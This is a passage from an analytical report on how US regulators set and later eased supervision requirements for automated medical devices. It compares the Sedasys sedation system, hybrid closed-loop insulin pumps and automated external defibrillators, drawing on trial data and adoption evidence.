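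Clinics like this were a large part of the market Ethicon wanted. In a 2010 statement published by BioSpace, *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial*, the company said that gastroenterologists in most settings lacked broad access to anesthesiologists. The backup rule therefore excluded the customers who most clearly needed the device.

Staffing costs suggest that the conditions were not the only reason Sedasys failed. An employed anesthesiologist with a full schedule costs less per procedure than the machine's fee, with or without the backup rule. Benefits, malpractice insurance and gaps in the schedule would narrow the difference, but the machine saved a lot only when compared with what anesthesia professionals billed, rather than what they cost to employ.

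The backup rule added little or no burden for a hospital that already had anesthesia staff, as long as someone could leave other work in an emergency. Hospitals that perform surgery have such staff, so many of them should have wanted Sedasys if the rule had been the main obstacle.

### Who would have kept the saving

Fee-for-service payment is one reason to think the conditions did not cause Sedasys to fail. Under this system, an insurer pays for each service separately, so an anesthesia professional can bill the insurer separately from the gastroenterologist, and the clinic pays nothing for the sedation. If the clinic switched to Sedasys, the insurer saved the anesthesia fee, but the clinic had to pay Johnson & Johnson unless the insurer agreed to cover the machine.

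Ethicon's 2010 statement promoted Sedasys by projecting that a single health plan could save about $163 million on colonoscopies and $131 million on upper endoscopies in 2015 if machines like it handled 80% of the procedures that would otherwise involve an anesthesiologist. Those savings would have gone to the health plan, but Ethicon was trying to persuade clinics and hospitals.

The incentive was worse for practices that employed their own anesthesiologists, as Vargo acknowledged some did. In the busy room from the example, a practice that collected $260 per procedure and paid its anesthesiologist $80 would keep $180. With Sedasys it would lose that $180 and pay a $175 fee, leaving it $355 worse off per patient. An insurer could have changed this by paying clinics to use the machine or by refusing to pay for anesthesia in healthy patients.

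At Toledo Hospital, by contrast, anesthesiologists were in short supply, so the gastroenterologist Michael Basista had usually sedated patients himself with a drug such as midazolam. Sedasys replaced a cheap drug there, and its benefit was speed. Patients were ready to leave in 15 minutes, most of the recovery beds were empty, and the hospital was considering cutting a nursing shift in the recovery area. It also thought it could add two or three procedures a day to the usual 15 in each suite.

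At $175 each, Sedasys fees would have come to $2,975 a day for 17 procedures and $3,150 for 18. If the extra patients alone had to cover the fees, each would have had to bring in about $1,500 more than the other costs of the procedure in the first case, or $1,050 more in the second. A hospital with a waiting list might have managed that, but one without extra patients would mostly have been paying for a less busy recovery room.

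Payment also helps explain why the delay in approval hurt Sedasys. According to HealthLeaders, about 14% of colonoscopy patients had anesthesia services in 2003, over 30% in 2009 and close to 50% in 2013. Ethicon applied for approval in 2008 and received it in 2013. In those years many more gastroenterologists got used to having someone else give propofol and bill for it. The FDA's initial refusal may therefore have lost Sedasys more customers than the conditions it eventually set did, though nobody appears to have measured this.

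### Opposition and the depth of sedation

When approval looked likely, the anesthesiologists' professional society dropped its outright opposition to Sedasys and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. Some hospital staff also resisted. Joseph Sferra, who ran surgical services at Toledo, had to overcome their objections before the hospital could adopt the machine. A hospital depends on its anesthesiologists for surgery, so an administrator might well decide that a cheaper colonoscopy was not worth a dispute with them. Such opposition would have worked even if the FDA had imposed no conditions.

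The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics blames the society's opposition for Sedasys's commercial failure. It relied on open-access articles and reports and did not interview hospitals that declined to buy the device, so readers can learn little from its summary about how many sales were lost because of the opposition.

Other critics blame the machine itself. Mahmoud and Mason say it failed because it could lower the dose of propofol but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for the fast turnover of upper endoscopies, and patients and staff were dissatisfied with a limit of moderate sedation. The complaint about speed is understandable, because in Ethicon's two early studies the loading dose alone took three minutes and the average examination lasted less than seven.

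The limit on sedation depth was probably a bigger problem. *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara, 2014) warned before the launch that endoscopists often need deep sedation to complete a procedure. It also said the machine might create problems that raised costs instead of cutting them.

The results from hospitals that used Sedasys do not support the strongest version of this criticism. Lin and colleagues report that doctors at Virginia Mason successfully completed about 99% of procedures with Sedasys, the same as with the older sedatives. According to the FDA, doctors doing colonoscopies in the approval trial rated their satisfaction at 92 out of 100 with Sedasys and 76 with the usual sedation. Patients were about equally satisfied with both.

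But those doctors were comparing Sedasys with midazolam and an opioid. A gastroenterologist who worked with an anesthesiologist would have compared it with deep propofol sedation, where the patient lies still and someone else handles the drugs. For that doctor, Sedasys meant lighter sedation and more work. Basista and his two nurses had to watch patients constantly, and during one procedure a nurse had to tell a drowsy patient to breathe deeply because the machine had reacted to a mildly low oxygen reading. The trial could not show whether doctors like this would switch, yet their patients' anesthesia bills were the ones Sedasys was supposed to reduce.

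It is hard to say how much the FDA shaped the design. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics describes the machine's inability to raise the dose as a safety measure added to win approval. But Ethicon had long presented Sedasys as a machine for minimal to moderate sedation, and in 2010, before it agreed to the final conditions, it was already describing automatic control that only reduced or stopped the drug. The FDA may still have influenced the design earlier, because it met with the company six times between 2002 and 2004. The limit to lighter sedation made Sedasys less attractive to many endoscopists, but it was also part of the case for approval, because deeper sedation would have undermined the argument for letting a team without anesthesia training use the machine.

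### Europe and Canada

Europe and Canada could have provided a useful test, because regulators there approved Sedasys three years before the FDA did. Ethicon Endo-Surgery (2010) announced that the machine had received a European CE mark for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, and that Health Canada had approved it for routine colonoscopy by teams of healthcare professionals. Australia also approved it that year. The company described Sedasys as a machine for physicians and nurses and mentioned no requirement for an anesthesia professional on site. But a press release may omit conditions, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

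Ethicon hoped to launch in Europe and Canada as early as the end of 2010, but there appears to be no public record of sales in either. The FDA's record of the 2015 recall lists distribution only within the United States, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics treats October 2014 as the launch date. A commercial failure abroad, without a backup rule, would have been good evidence that the American conditions were not decisive. But if Ethicon never tried to sell the machine there, the approvals show only that permission was not enough to persuade the company to launch.

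European hospitals may have had less need for the machine anyway. In Germany, for instance, nurses could already give propofol without it. Many countries also had target-controlled infusion pumps, which regulators first approved for propofol in 1996. A clinician sets the desired concentration of the drug in the patient's blood or brain, and the pump keeps adjusting the infusion rate to reach it. The pump estimates the current concentration with a mathematical model that uses details such as the patient's age and weight and accounts for propofol that has built up in other tissues.

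Most of these pumps do not measure how the patient responds. If the model is wrong for a particular patient, a clinician has to notice and change the target, so *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol* says that continuous clinical monitoring remains essential. According to Egan, Sedasys's dosing scheme imitated this approach without being a true target-controlled system. Sedasys also responded automatically to the patient's oxygen and breathing.

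American hospitals could not buy target-controlled infusion pumps when Sedasys was on sale. *Target-Controlled Infusions* (2016) describes the technology as approved worldwide except in the United States. It was still not approved there in 2022, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. Sedasys therefore had less competition from other automated pumps in the United States than it would have in Europe.

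### The same protocol with ordinary pumps

The results at Virginia Mason after the withdrawal are more informative than the foreign approvals. Nurses there used ordinary pumps to follow the Sedasys protocol, a method Lin and colleagues call nurse-administered propofol continuous infusion sedation. Among the 3,331 patients sedated this way, mask ventilation was no more common than with Sedasys, and the other results were at least as good.

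| | Older sedatives | Sedasys | Nurse with an ordinary pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures completed successfully | 99.0–99.3% | 98.8–99.0% | 99.1–99.2% |
| Recovery time, minutes | 52.4 | 31.7 | 24.8 |
| Awake on arrival in the recovery unit | 40.8% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

Patients and clinicians were also generally more satisfied with the nurse-run pumps than with either of the earlier methods.

The faster recovery that hospitals liked about Sedasys seems to have come mainly from propofol. Switching from the older sedatives to Sedasys cut recovery time by about 21 minutes, and patients recovered another 7 minutes faster after the hospital replaced the machine with an ordinary pump. The second improvement may be due more to the staff's growing experience with propofol than to the pump.

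Even equal results would have weighed against buying Sedasys. At $175 per procedure, Virginia Mason would have paid about $580,000 in fees for those 3,331 patients over eight months, and it already owned the pumps. The protocol came from Sedasys, but a hospital can keep following it without renting the machine.

Unlike an ordinary pump, Sedasys had FDA approval for a gastroenterology team to give propofol. A team that gave the drug through an ordinary pump went against the training warning on the propofol label, which many hospitals might have been unwilling to do. Without the backup rule, Sedasys would have been worth more to cautious clinics that had no anesthesia professional, but a hospital as confident as Virginia Mason could still have gotten the same results more cheaply.

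### Low sales and the unfinished studies

The conditions may also have made low sales self-perpetuating. The backup rule discouraged clinics from adopting Sedasys, so few patients were available for the two studies that could have led to the rule's removal. Without those studies, the rule remained in place and sales stayed low.

It is plausible that the conditions caused Sedasys to fail commercially, but the evidence is thin. The rule clearly excluded some customers, but payment, opposition and the device's design would also have kept sales down. The evidence that low sales caused the studies to fail is weaker. Four hospitals as busy as Virginia Mason would have sedated enough patients for the larger study in about six months, although the other three may have been much smaller. A shortage of patients cannot easily explain why the alarm-response study stopped at 51, because Virginia Mason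 alone sedated far more patients than that study needed.

The company has not publicly said that low sales stopped the studies. The simplest explanation is that they ended because Johnson & Johnson abandoned the product. Low sales may have weakened the financial case for the studies, rather than leaving too few patients to enroll. The company would have had to pay for two studies with very strict pass criteria while the machine was probably bringing in a few million dollars a year at most. If the studies had succeeded, the company could have sold the machine to clinics without anesthesia staff, but insurers would still have been paying many competing clinics to use an anesthesiologist.

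## Whether supervision duties were eased as evidence came in: automated insulin delivery

Unlike Sedasys, automated insulin delivery has lasted long enough for the FDA to loosen several of its conditions. Since 2016 the FDA has extended its use from teenagers and adults to children as young as two, dropped routine fingerstick calibration for newer sensors, and accepted systems that hand control back to the user less often. Most of these changes came with a better sensor or algorithm, so they are only partial evidence that the FDA loosened conditions because of a device's own record.

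### How a hybrid system doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a steady background supply of insulin and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin can cause severe hypoglycemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may have a seizure or lose consciousness. Too little can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

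A hybrid closed-loop system automates the background supply of insulin. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose and sends a reading to a pump every five minutes. A dosing algorithm compares each reading with a target and adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers. The review *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* calls these systems "hybrid" because the user still has to program a dose for each meal. Injected insulin acts too slowly for the algorithm to catch up with a large meal once glucose is rising.

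Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first of these systems on the market. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, it uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which adds two terms to the simple rule for the patient-warming blanket. In its basic form:

insulin rate = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

The error is the sensor reading minus the target, so a reading of 180 mg/dL with a target of 120 gives an error of 60. If glucose has been high for hours, the second term adds insulin. If glucose is already falling, the third term is negative and reduces the insulin rate before the reading reaches the target.

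The supervisor is the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child. Patients have a strong motive to prevent harm and can often feel when something is wrong. But most have no medical training, and they are on duty at all hours, including while asleep.

### What the FDA required of the 670G

Medtronic filed its application in June 2016 and the FDA approved it on September 28, without convening an advisory panel. The FDA (2016) approval order limited the system to people aged 14 and over. Medtronic also had to warn, in the manual and in all advertising, that the system might be unsafe for children under 7 and that nobody who needed less than 8 units of insulin a day should use it.

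The order made the 670G available only by prescription and required the labeling to specify what training or experience practitioners needed. The contraindications did more to define who could supervise the pump. According to *MiniMed 670G System*, the consulting firm Innolitics' copy of the FDA's safety summary, the pump was not recommended for people who would not or could not test their blood four times a day or stay in contact with a health professional. It was also not recommended for anyone whose sight or hearing was too poor to notice its alarms.

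These users had a lot to do:

- They calibrated the sensor with a fingerstick blood test at least every 12 hours, and preferably four times a day.
- They estimated the carbohydrate in each meal and delivered a dose for it.
- If the pump recommended an extra dose to correct high glucose, they checked with a fingerstick and decided whether to give it.

Users also had to deal with faults. The pump switched to a fallback mode called Safe Basal if it lost the sensor signal for more than five minutes, if the sensor and a fingerstick disagreed, or if it detected that the user was getting too much or too little background insulin. In this mode it gave insulin at a fixed rate while the user dealt with the problem. If the problem remained after 90 minutes, the pump left automatic mode, which Medtronic calls Auto Mode, and the user had to manage the background insulin as well.

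The main trial had no control group. It followed 123 people at ten sites for about three months of home use. They spent 72.2% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range, compared with 66.7% during two weeks without automation. Time at or below 70 fell from 5.9% to 3.3%, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis.

Every trial participant needed a companion in the same building at night who could hear the alarms. The approval order contains no such requirement, so the FDA required less supervision in ordinary use than the trial had provided, whereas for Sedasys it had required more.

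Other researchers also tested closed-loop systems at home with no professional watching. In *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, 40 adults and adolescents chose to use one on 87% of nights. A later randomized trial, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, covered day and night for 12 weeks. Time in the target glucose range was 10.8 percentage points higher than with a pump and sensor without closed-loop control.

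The FDA ordered a one-year safety study of the 670G as a monitoring condition and gave Medtronic 30 days to submit a protocol. Medtronic met the deadline, and the FDA approved the protocol that December, according to Beudamed's *P160017 S004*. The order set no pass mark and, unlike the FDA's conditions for Sedasys, did not make any restriction depend on the study's result.

### How many people stopped using automatic mode

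Many users found the work too much. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) found in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* that most people who gave up automatic mode did so within three months. Of the 26 who were no longer using it after a year, 16 blamed the sensor, 3 had trouble getting supplies and 3 feared hypoglycemia.

Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) describes a study led by Cari Berget, a nurse and researcher. Young people's time in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. Berget cited how much work they felt the system required. But 21 of the 28 who gave up automatic mode also stopped wearing the sensor, so some may have disliked the sensor more than the automation.

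Patients at Boston Children's Hospital complained mainly about calibrations and forced exits from automatic mode, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019). An American study reported by the limbic, a medical news site, and *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* both found lower dropout rates.

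| Study | Users | Stopped using automatic mode | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lal and colleagues | 79, aged 9 to 61 | 33% | 12 months |
| Berget's study, in Healio | 92, average age 16 | 30% | 6 months |
| American study, in the limbic | 276 children and adults | 20% | 12 months |
| Boston study, from the Endocrine Society | 83, aged 6 to 25 | 19% | Several months |
| Australian youth study | 71, average age 12 | 14% | More than 6 months |

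These rates exclude people who never turned on automatic mode. The review *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* cites a diverse group of adults, 31% of whom never turned it on.

Exits from automatic mode were frequent even under trial conditions. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, a trial in ages 7 to 13, recorded an average of 5.8 exits per child per week. Prolonged high glucose was among the main causes. The children still spent more time in automatic mode than adolescents in an earlier trial (medians of 80.6% and 75.8%), probably because the children's parents were more involved.

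Many people who kept the system also found it a burden. In *Real-world, patient-reported and clinic data from individuals with type 1 diabetes* (2021), 80 of the 132 people who had started automatic mode were still using it after a year and answered questionnaires. More than half of them reported that alarms interrupted their sleep, and 40% disliked how often the system exited automatic mode.

### Whether the demands made the system less safe

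The supervision demands clearly reduced use of the system. Evidence that they made the system less safe is much weaker. People who left automatic mode usually went back to running the pump by hand, so they lost a benefit but faced no new kind of danger. In Berget's study, average time in the target range rose from 50.7% to 56.9% over six months even though 30% of the group had given up automatic mode.

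Lal et al. and Berget et al. both found that people who spent more time in automatic mode had better long-term glucose control. This does not prove that leaving automatic mode did harm, because people who keep up with calibrations may also manage the rest of their diabetes more carefully.

The fallback mode contributed to at least one episode of severe high glucose. Participants in the main 670G trial had 17 such episodes after the two-week run-in. In one, doubtful sensor values had put the pump into Safe Basal, and the fixed rate was too low for the patient. The FDA's summary records no design change, because the pump was behaving as intended. Infusion set problems (with the tubing or the site where it enters the skin) caused six episodes, and a battery-related fault, which Medtronic fixed in the software, caused another five.

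The rule that ended automatic mode after prolonged high glucose was harder to justify. It left users to manage their own glucose when it was already out of control and they might be asleep. High glucose that does not respond to insulin can mean that the tubing is blocked, so someone does need to check, but an alarm can prompt them to do so without turning off the automation.

Timothy Bailey, a diabetes specialist quoted by The Hospitalist, says regulators first saw these exits as a safety feature because they assumed the existing standard of care was safe. They later recognized that hybrid systems were generally safer than managing insulin without a closed loop, and allowed newer systems to have fewer such rules.

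FLAIR, a randomized trial, gives the best evidence on this change. It compared the 670G with Medtronic's next algorithm, which did not exit automated mode because of high glucose and could give correction doses by itself. The 113 participants, aged 14 to 29, used each system for three months.

Participants spent 67% of the time in the target range with the new algorithm and 63% with the 670G, a difference of almost an hour a day. They spent 0.45% of the time below 54 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, with the new algorithm and 0.50% with the 670G. The new system therefore required less work from users without causing more low glucose, although one participant had severe hypoglycemia on it after giving extra insulin by hand. The trial could not separate the effect of fewer exits from that of automatic corrections.

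None of these studies was large enough to rule out rare harm. The children's trial had no severe hypoglycemia in 13,738 patient-days, but that is less than 38 patient-years. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still have been as high as 8 cases per 100 patient-years.

### How the FDA eased the conditions

The FDA changed the age limit first, lowering the 670G's minimum age from 14 to 7 in June 2018 based on a study of 105 children at nine sites, according to a later Innolitics record also titled *MiniMed 670G System*. This is the clearest case of the agency relaxing a condition because of new data on the same system.

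In August 2020 the FDA approved the 670G's successor, the 770G, for children as young as 2. The new pump had a different wireless connection but kept the same algorithm. Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System* records that the FDA had given this application priority because children aged 2 to 6 had no approved alternative.

In December 2019 the FDA also created a new category of device, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. This is dosing software that can work with separately made sensors and pumps. Tandem Diabetes Care had filed a De Novo request for its Control-IQ software that July. The FDA put the category in class II, and its special controls appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022):

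- The maker must have clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the device, and a human-factors study showing that they can use it safely.
- Treatment must remain safe when the software loses contact with the sensor or pump.
- The device must log its commands, malfunctions and alarms, and whether anyone acknowledged the alarms.
- The maker must have a training plan for users and health professionals.
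- The label must rule out use in children except where evidence shows it is safe.

The FDA can also require data collection after a device goes on sale, as it did for Control-IQ. The controls require the maker to show that ordinary users can supervise the device, but they do not require a professional to watch it. Under the logging rule, the kind of record that the Sedasys alarm-response study was supposed to collect also becomes routine.

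The evidence for Control-IQ was stronger than for the 670G. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* describes a six-month randomized trial in which 112 people used the software and 56 used a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The Control-IQ group spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 59% for the control group. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed. High glucose with ketones was also more common in that group, possibly because the two groups reported it differently.

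Control-IQ's sensor needed no fingersticks for calibration or dosing decisions, according to AJMC's *Tandem Gets FDA Clearance for Insulin Pump System*. Medtronic matched this with the 780G, which the FDA approved in April 2023. European regulators had cleared the 780G in June 2020, and MedTech Dive attributes the later American launch to a regulatory delay.

| | 670G (2016) | Control-IQ (2019) | 780G with newer sensor (2023) |
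|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age at first approval | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Required calibration | At least every 12 hours | None | None |
| Correction doses | User decides | Automatic | Automatic |
| Meal doses | User | User | User |
| Minimum daily insulin | 8 units | 10 units | 8 units |

The FDA approved the 780G with two sensors. According to the FDA's summary, people using the older one still had to calibrate every 12 hours and be willing to do four fingersticks a day. With the newer one, they only had to be willing to do fingersticks when needed. The same person could use the same pump with either sensor, so the duty depended on the sensor.

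The summary also says Medtronic adjusted the pump's safeguards "to reduce Auto Mode exits". In a 157-person American trial of the new algorithm, exits averaged 1.3 a week, and users started 29% of them. The 780G kept the 90-minute limit on its fallback mode and still required a prescription, contact with a health professional and a user able to notice alarms.

### Use and safety problems up to 2026

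People have been much more willing to keep using the newer systems. In *Real-World Use of a New Hybrid Closed Loop Improves Glycemic Control*, young people were using Control-IQ 86.4% of the time at six months, and fewer than 4% had stopped. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, a 2023 review, reports median use above 80% for several newer systems. In a 2026 study, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 4 of 80 children and adolescents stopped using their pumps within six months. These groups may have differed from the early 670G users, but the fall in the share who stopped, from about 30% to 5% or less, is too large to dismiss.

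Most users of Loop, open-source dosing software, also kept using it. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* found that 3% of participants were known to have stopped within six months, and another 11% stopped sending data. Even if all those who stopped sending data had quit, the rate would be less than half that in Berget's study, although people who choose open-source software are probably unusually committed.

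Doctors now treat automated insulin delivery as standard care. The American Diabetes Association recommends it as the preferred way to give insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. In a pilot by England's National Health Service, adults whose diabetes had been poorly controlled increased their time in the target glucose range by 28.5 percentage points, or nearly seven hours a day.

Users still have a role, however. The Omnipod 5 algorithm, which the FDA cleared again in December 2025 under the 2019 category, still has a manual mode, according to Innolitics. Tandem's current software is not for children under 2, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology*.

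Hardware still fails. In early 2020 the FDA gave its most serious classification to a recall of Medtronic's 600-series pumps, which include the 670G. A broken or missing ring could leave the cartridge loose and cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It reported seven deaths worldwide that may have been connected to the fault. Some automated insulin delivery systems use the Libre 3 Plus.

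A false reading is especially dangerous in a closed loop because the pump acts on it, and may withhold needed insulin if the sensor reads too low or give an overdose if it reads too high. The 670G's fingersticks were a nuisance, but they gave the system an independent measurement, and automatic control stopped when that measurement didn't match the sensor's. Someone with a sensor that needs no calibration may not check it until they feel ill. Dropping the fingersticks was probably still right, given how many people they drove away, but trials with one or two hundred participants could not show how often fingersticks would have caught a rare sensor fault.

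### Why the FDA could ease these conditions but not those on Sedasys

The alternative to automation was riskier for people with diabetes than for patients having a colonoscopy. Without automation, the same patient or parent would have dosed insulin, a dangerous drug, by hand, day and night. Keeping hybrid pumps off the market would not have given them a better supervisor. Colonoscopy patients could instead have an anesthesia professional or the older sedatives, so the FDA had more reason to wait for evidence on automated sedation.

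The supervisor's interests also differed, because patients aren't paid to calibrate a sensor and no profession loses fees when they stop. Patients also bear the burden of supervision themselves and decide whether to keep using the product. When users abandoned the 670G over alarms and fingersticks, Medtronic had a commercial reason to design a system that needed fewer of them. Ethicon could not remove the requirement for an on-site anesthesia professional by redesigning its product, because only the FDA could lift it.

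Payment was an obstacle for both insulin systems and Sedasys, though there is little evidence for insulin systems. AJMC's *Trial Results Published for Medtronic's MiniMed 670G* reports that Medicare had for years refused to pay routinely for continuous glucose sensors and agreed to fund one only in early 2017. Medtronic planned its launch for that spring, partly to allow time to arrange insurance coverage, according to Today's Medical Developments. But an insurer that covered the pump was paying for a patient's long-term treatment, whereas with Sedasys the clinic paid the fee and the insurer could save money.

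Each insulin user also produced far more data than a Sedasys patient, who contributed one short procedure. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day, so 123 people wearing one continuously for 90 days would produce about 3.2 million readings. Researchers could compare each person's glucose before and after automation and see a difference within weeks. With Sedasys, the FDA was most concerned about patients needing rescue, and almost none did. Severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis are also rare, so the extra data from insulin users helped less with the worst harms.

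Finally, insulin-pump makers could ask for one change at a time, such as a lower age limit or a new sensor, and support it with a study suited to that request. If the 2018 study of younger children had gone badly, teenagers and adults could have kept using the 670G on the existing terms while Medtronic tried again. Ethicon, by contrast, needed to pass two strict studies before any clinic could use Sedasys without backup.

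## Whether narrow permitted use can replace a supervisor: defibrillators and eye-screening software

Regulators have let two kinds of device work with no expert watching. Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) let a bystander treat a cardiac arrest. IDx-DR, a program now sold as LumineticsCore, analyzes photographs of the eye to determine whether a patient with diabetes needs to see a specialist. For both, narrow limits on permitted use provide much of the protection that the nurse and the anesthesia professional provided for Sedasys. That protection is weakest when a device is used outside those limits, because often nobody present can tell when the device is wrong.

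### How a defibrillator decides on a shock

In many sudden cardiac arrests, the heart quivers and pumps no blood, a state called ventricular fibrillation. A shock can let a normal rhythm return. The AED reads the heart's electrical activity through two pads that the user sticks on the patient's chest. According to Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, an AED treats only ventricular fibrillation and pulseless ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart beats too fast to pump blood. The pads cannot detect a pulse, so the instructions tell the user to check first that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

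The FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* distinguishes semi-automated devices, which prompt the user to press a button, from fully automated ones, which deliver the shock themselves. St John's *What's the difference between a semi or fully automatic*, a New Zealand guide for buyers, explains that the button allows time for people to stand back, and that the device determines whether a shock is needed in both designs. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a bystander using a semi-automated device has the causal power to withhold a shock but no epistemic access to the patient's heart rhythm, and can see only whether someone is touching the patient.

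American regulators do not require AEDs to have a shock button. In February 2018 the FDA approved a family of Defibtech AEDs that included models with the button and "AUTO" models without it. Innolitics' *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100, Lifeline/ReviveR AUTO DDU-120, Lifeline/ReviveR VIEW DDU-2300* shows that one application covered them all.

### From prescription to home sale

Until 2004, Americans needed a prescription to buy an AED for the home, although CBS News reported that about 80% of sudden cardiac arrests happen there. In April 2004, Philips applied to sell its HeartStart Home model over the counter. An advisory panel backed the application in July, and the FDA cleared it on September 16, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

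Philips had to show that lay people could use its defibrillator safely with only the written instructions and the device's prompts. The company tested whether untrained users could set it up, place the pads promptly, follow the voice prompts and deliver a shock safely. The FDA's announcement, reprinted in ScienceBlog's *FDA Clears Over-the-Counter Sale of Defibrillator*, cites data showing that people could use it "without medical supervision". The agency still limited the clearance to use on people who were at least 8 years old or weighed at least 55 pounds. Philips also planned to study how the device performed in the general population, and FDA rules already required makers to be able to trace AED owners in case of a recall.

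The FDA did not allow every AED to be sold over the counter. Fifteen years after the first clearance, Philips (2019) described its HeartStart Home and OnSite models as the only ones American consumers could buy that way. RegDataLab's *MKJ — Automated External Defibrillators (Non-Wearable) Class III* lists the main category of AEDs as prescription-only. But the prescription requirement controls who buys the device, so a traveler who takes an AED off an airport wall does not need a prescription.

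In 2017, 20 states still required or encouraged a licensed health professional or other medical authority to oversee public AED programs, compared with 21 in 2010, according to the CDC's *Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) State Law Fact Sheet*. Over the same period, the number of states that required users to report each clinical use fell from 22 to 19. Every state gave good-faith AED users some protection from civil liability, and all but three jurisdictions extended it to untrained rescuers.

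The FDA tightened its control of AED manufacturers while supervision of users stayed light. It received about 72,000 adverse event reports on AEDs between January 2005 and September 2014, and manufacturers began more than 100 recalls in that period, according to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016). In 2015 the agency moved AEDs from the 510(k) route to premarket approval. Several commenters objected that failures often came from users or poor maintenance, and wanted more training instead. The FDA answered in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (Federal Register, 2015) that its concern was how companies designed and manufactured the devices. Regulating the manufacturer is sensible for a machine whose user can't detect its faults.

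AEDs are easy to access, but bystanders do not routinely use them. The CDC cites a 2018 study in which bystanders used one before the ambulance arrived in only 10.8% of cardiac arrests in public places.

### Who makes the errors in real rescues

An AED stores the heart signal, so researchers can check its decisions afterward. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 recordings from 2012 to 2014. In 3,310 rhythm analyses, the devices advised a shock 1,091 times and no shock 2,219 times. They recognized 99% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the form with large, clear waves, and correctly advised no shock for 98% of rhythms that a shock would not help.

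| Error | Total | Device | Operator or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised a shock wrongly | 44 | 15 | 28 |
| Advised no shock wrongly | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Advised a shock that nobody delivered | 59 | 0 | 59 |

Errors affected about 4% of analyses, and 72% of those errors came from the operator or the circumstances of use. The cause of one incorrect piece of shock advice was unknown.

In 33 of the 59 cases where an advised shock was not delivered, the operator failed to deliver it. In 17 others someone removed the AED, in 8 the operator switched it off, and one had another cause. The confirmation step therefore lost about 3% of the shocks the devices advised (33 of 1,091). Some of those operators may have had a good reason to hold back, such as a person still touching the patient.

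A fully automatic AED would probably have delivered the 33 missed shocks, which account for about a quarter of the 129 errors. It would not have helped when people removed the device, switched it off or disturbed the signal during analysis. Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that such devices might prevent most of the errors, but their data support a smaller reduction.

A human veto would have had little benefit, since only two of the 44 wrong shock advices led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm. Bystanders would also have struggled to catch these errors. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose AED first correctly recognized a rhythm that a shock would not help. His heart then paused between beats while the device was still analyzing, and the device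 delivered a shock that only someone who could read the trace would have known was wrong.

These recordings are less useful for routine monitoring than they should be, because reading one out is complicated and the information does not always reach the hospital. *Resuscitation with an AED* reports this gap even though the AED's record is the only evidence of a shockable rhythm in 11–13% of cardiac arrests outside hospital.

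### What the shock button adds

The main argument for the button is that it keeps people from touching the patient during a shock. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*. They randomly assigned 176 untrained people to use a semi-automatic or a fully automatic version of the same AED on a mannequin while a bystander kept a hand on its arm. They could analyze 150 of the rescues.

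Both rescuer and bystander were clear of the victim in 34% of rescues with the automatic version and 18% with the button (p = 0.03). The button therefore did not make the shock safer and may have made it less safe. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic version's extra instructions helped, and that rescuers with a button to press paid less attention to the bystander. More worryingly, someone was touching the victim in most rescues with either design.

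In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, students delivered the first shock in an average of 77.5 seconds with a semi-automatic AED, which requires a button press, and 85.2 seconds with an automatic one. Brief instruction cut both times by more than 20 seconds, to 55 and 59.6 seconds. After instruction, three of the 118 students using the automatic device failed to deliver a shock, while everyone using the semi-automatic one succeeded. The automatic device's delay of five to eight seconds is small compared with the five minutes after which, according to the FDA, fibrillation becomes harder to treat.

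Other design features mattered more than the button. *Effects of AED device features on performance by untrained laypersons* compared six models and found that detailed voice instructions raised the share of users who placed the pads adequately from 68% to 97%. Step-by-step coaching raised the share who began chest compressions and rescue breathing from 51% to 84%.

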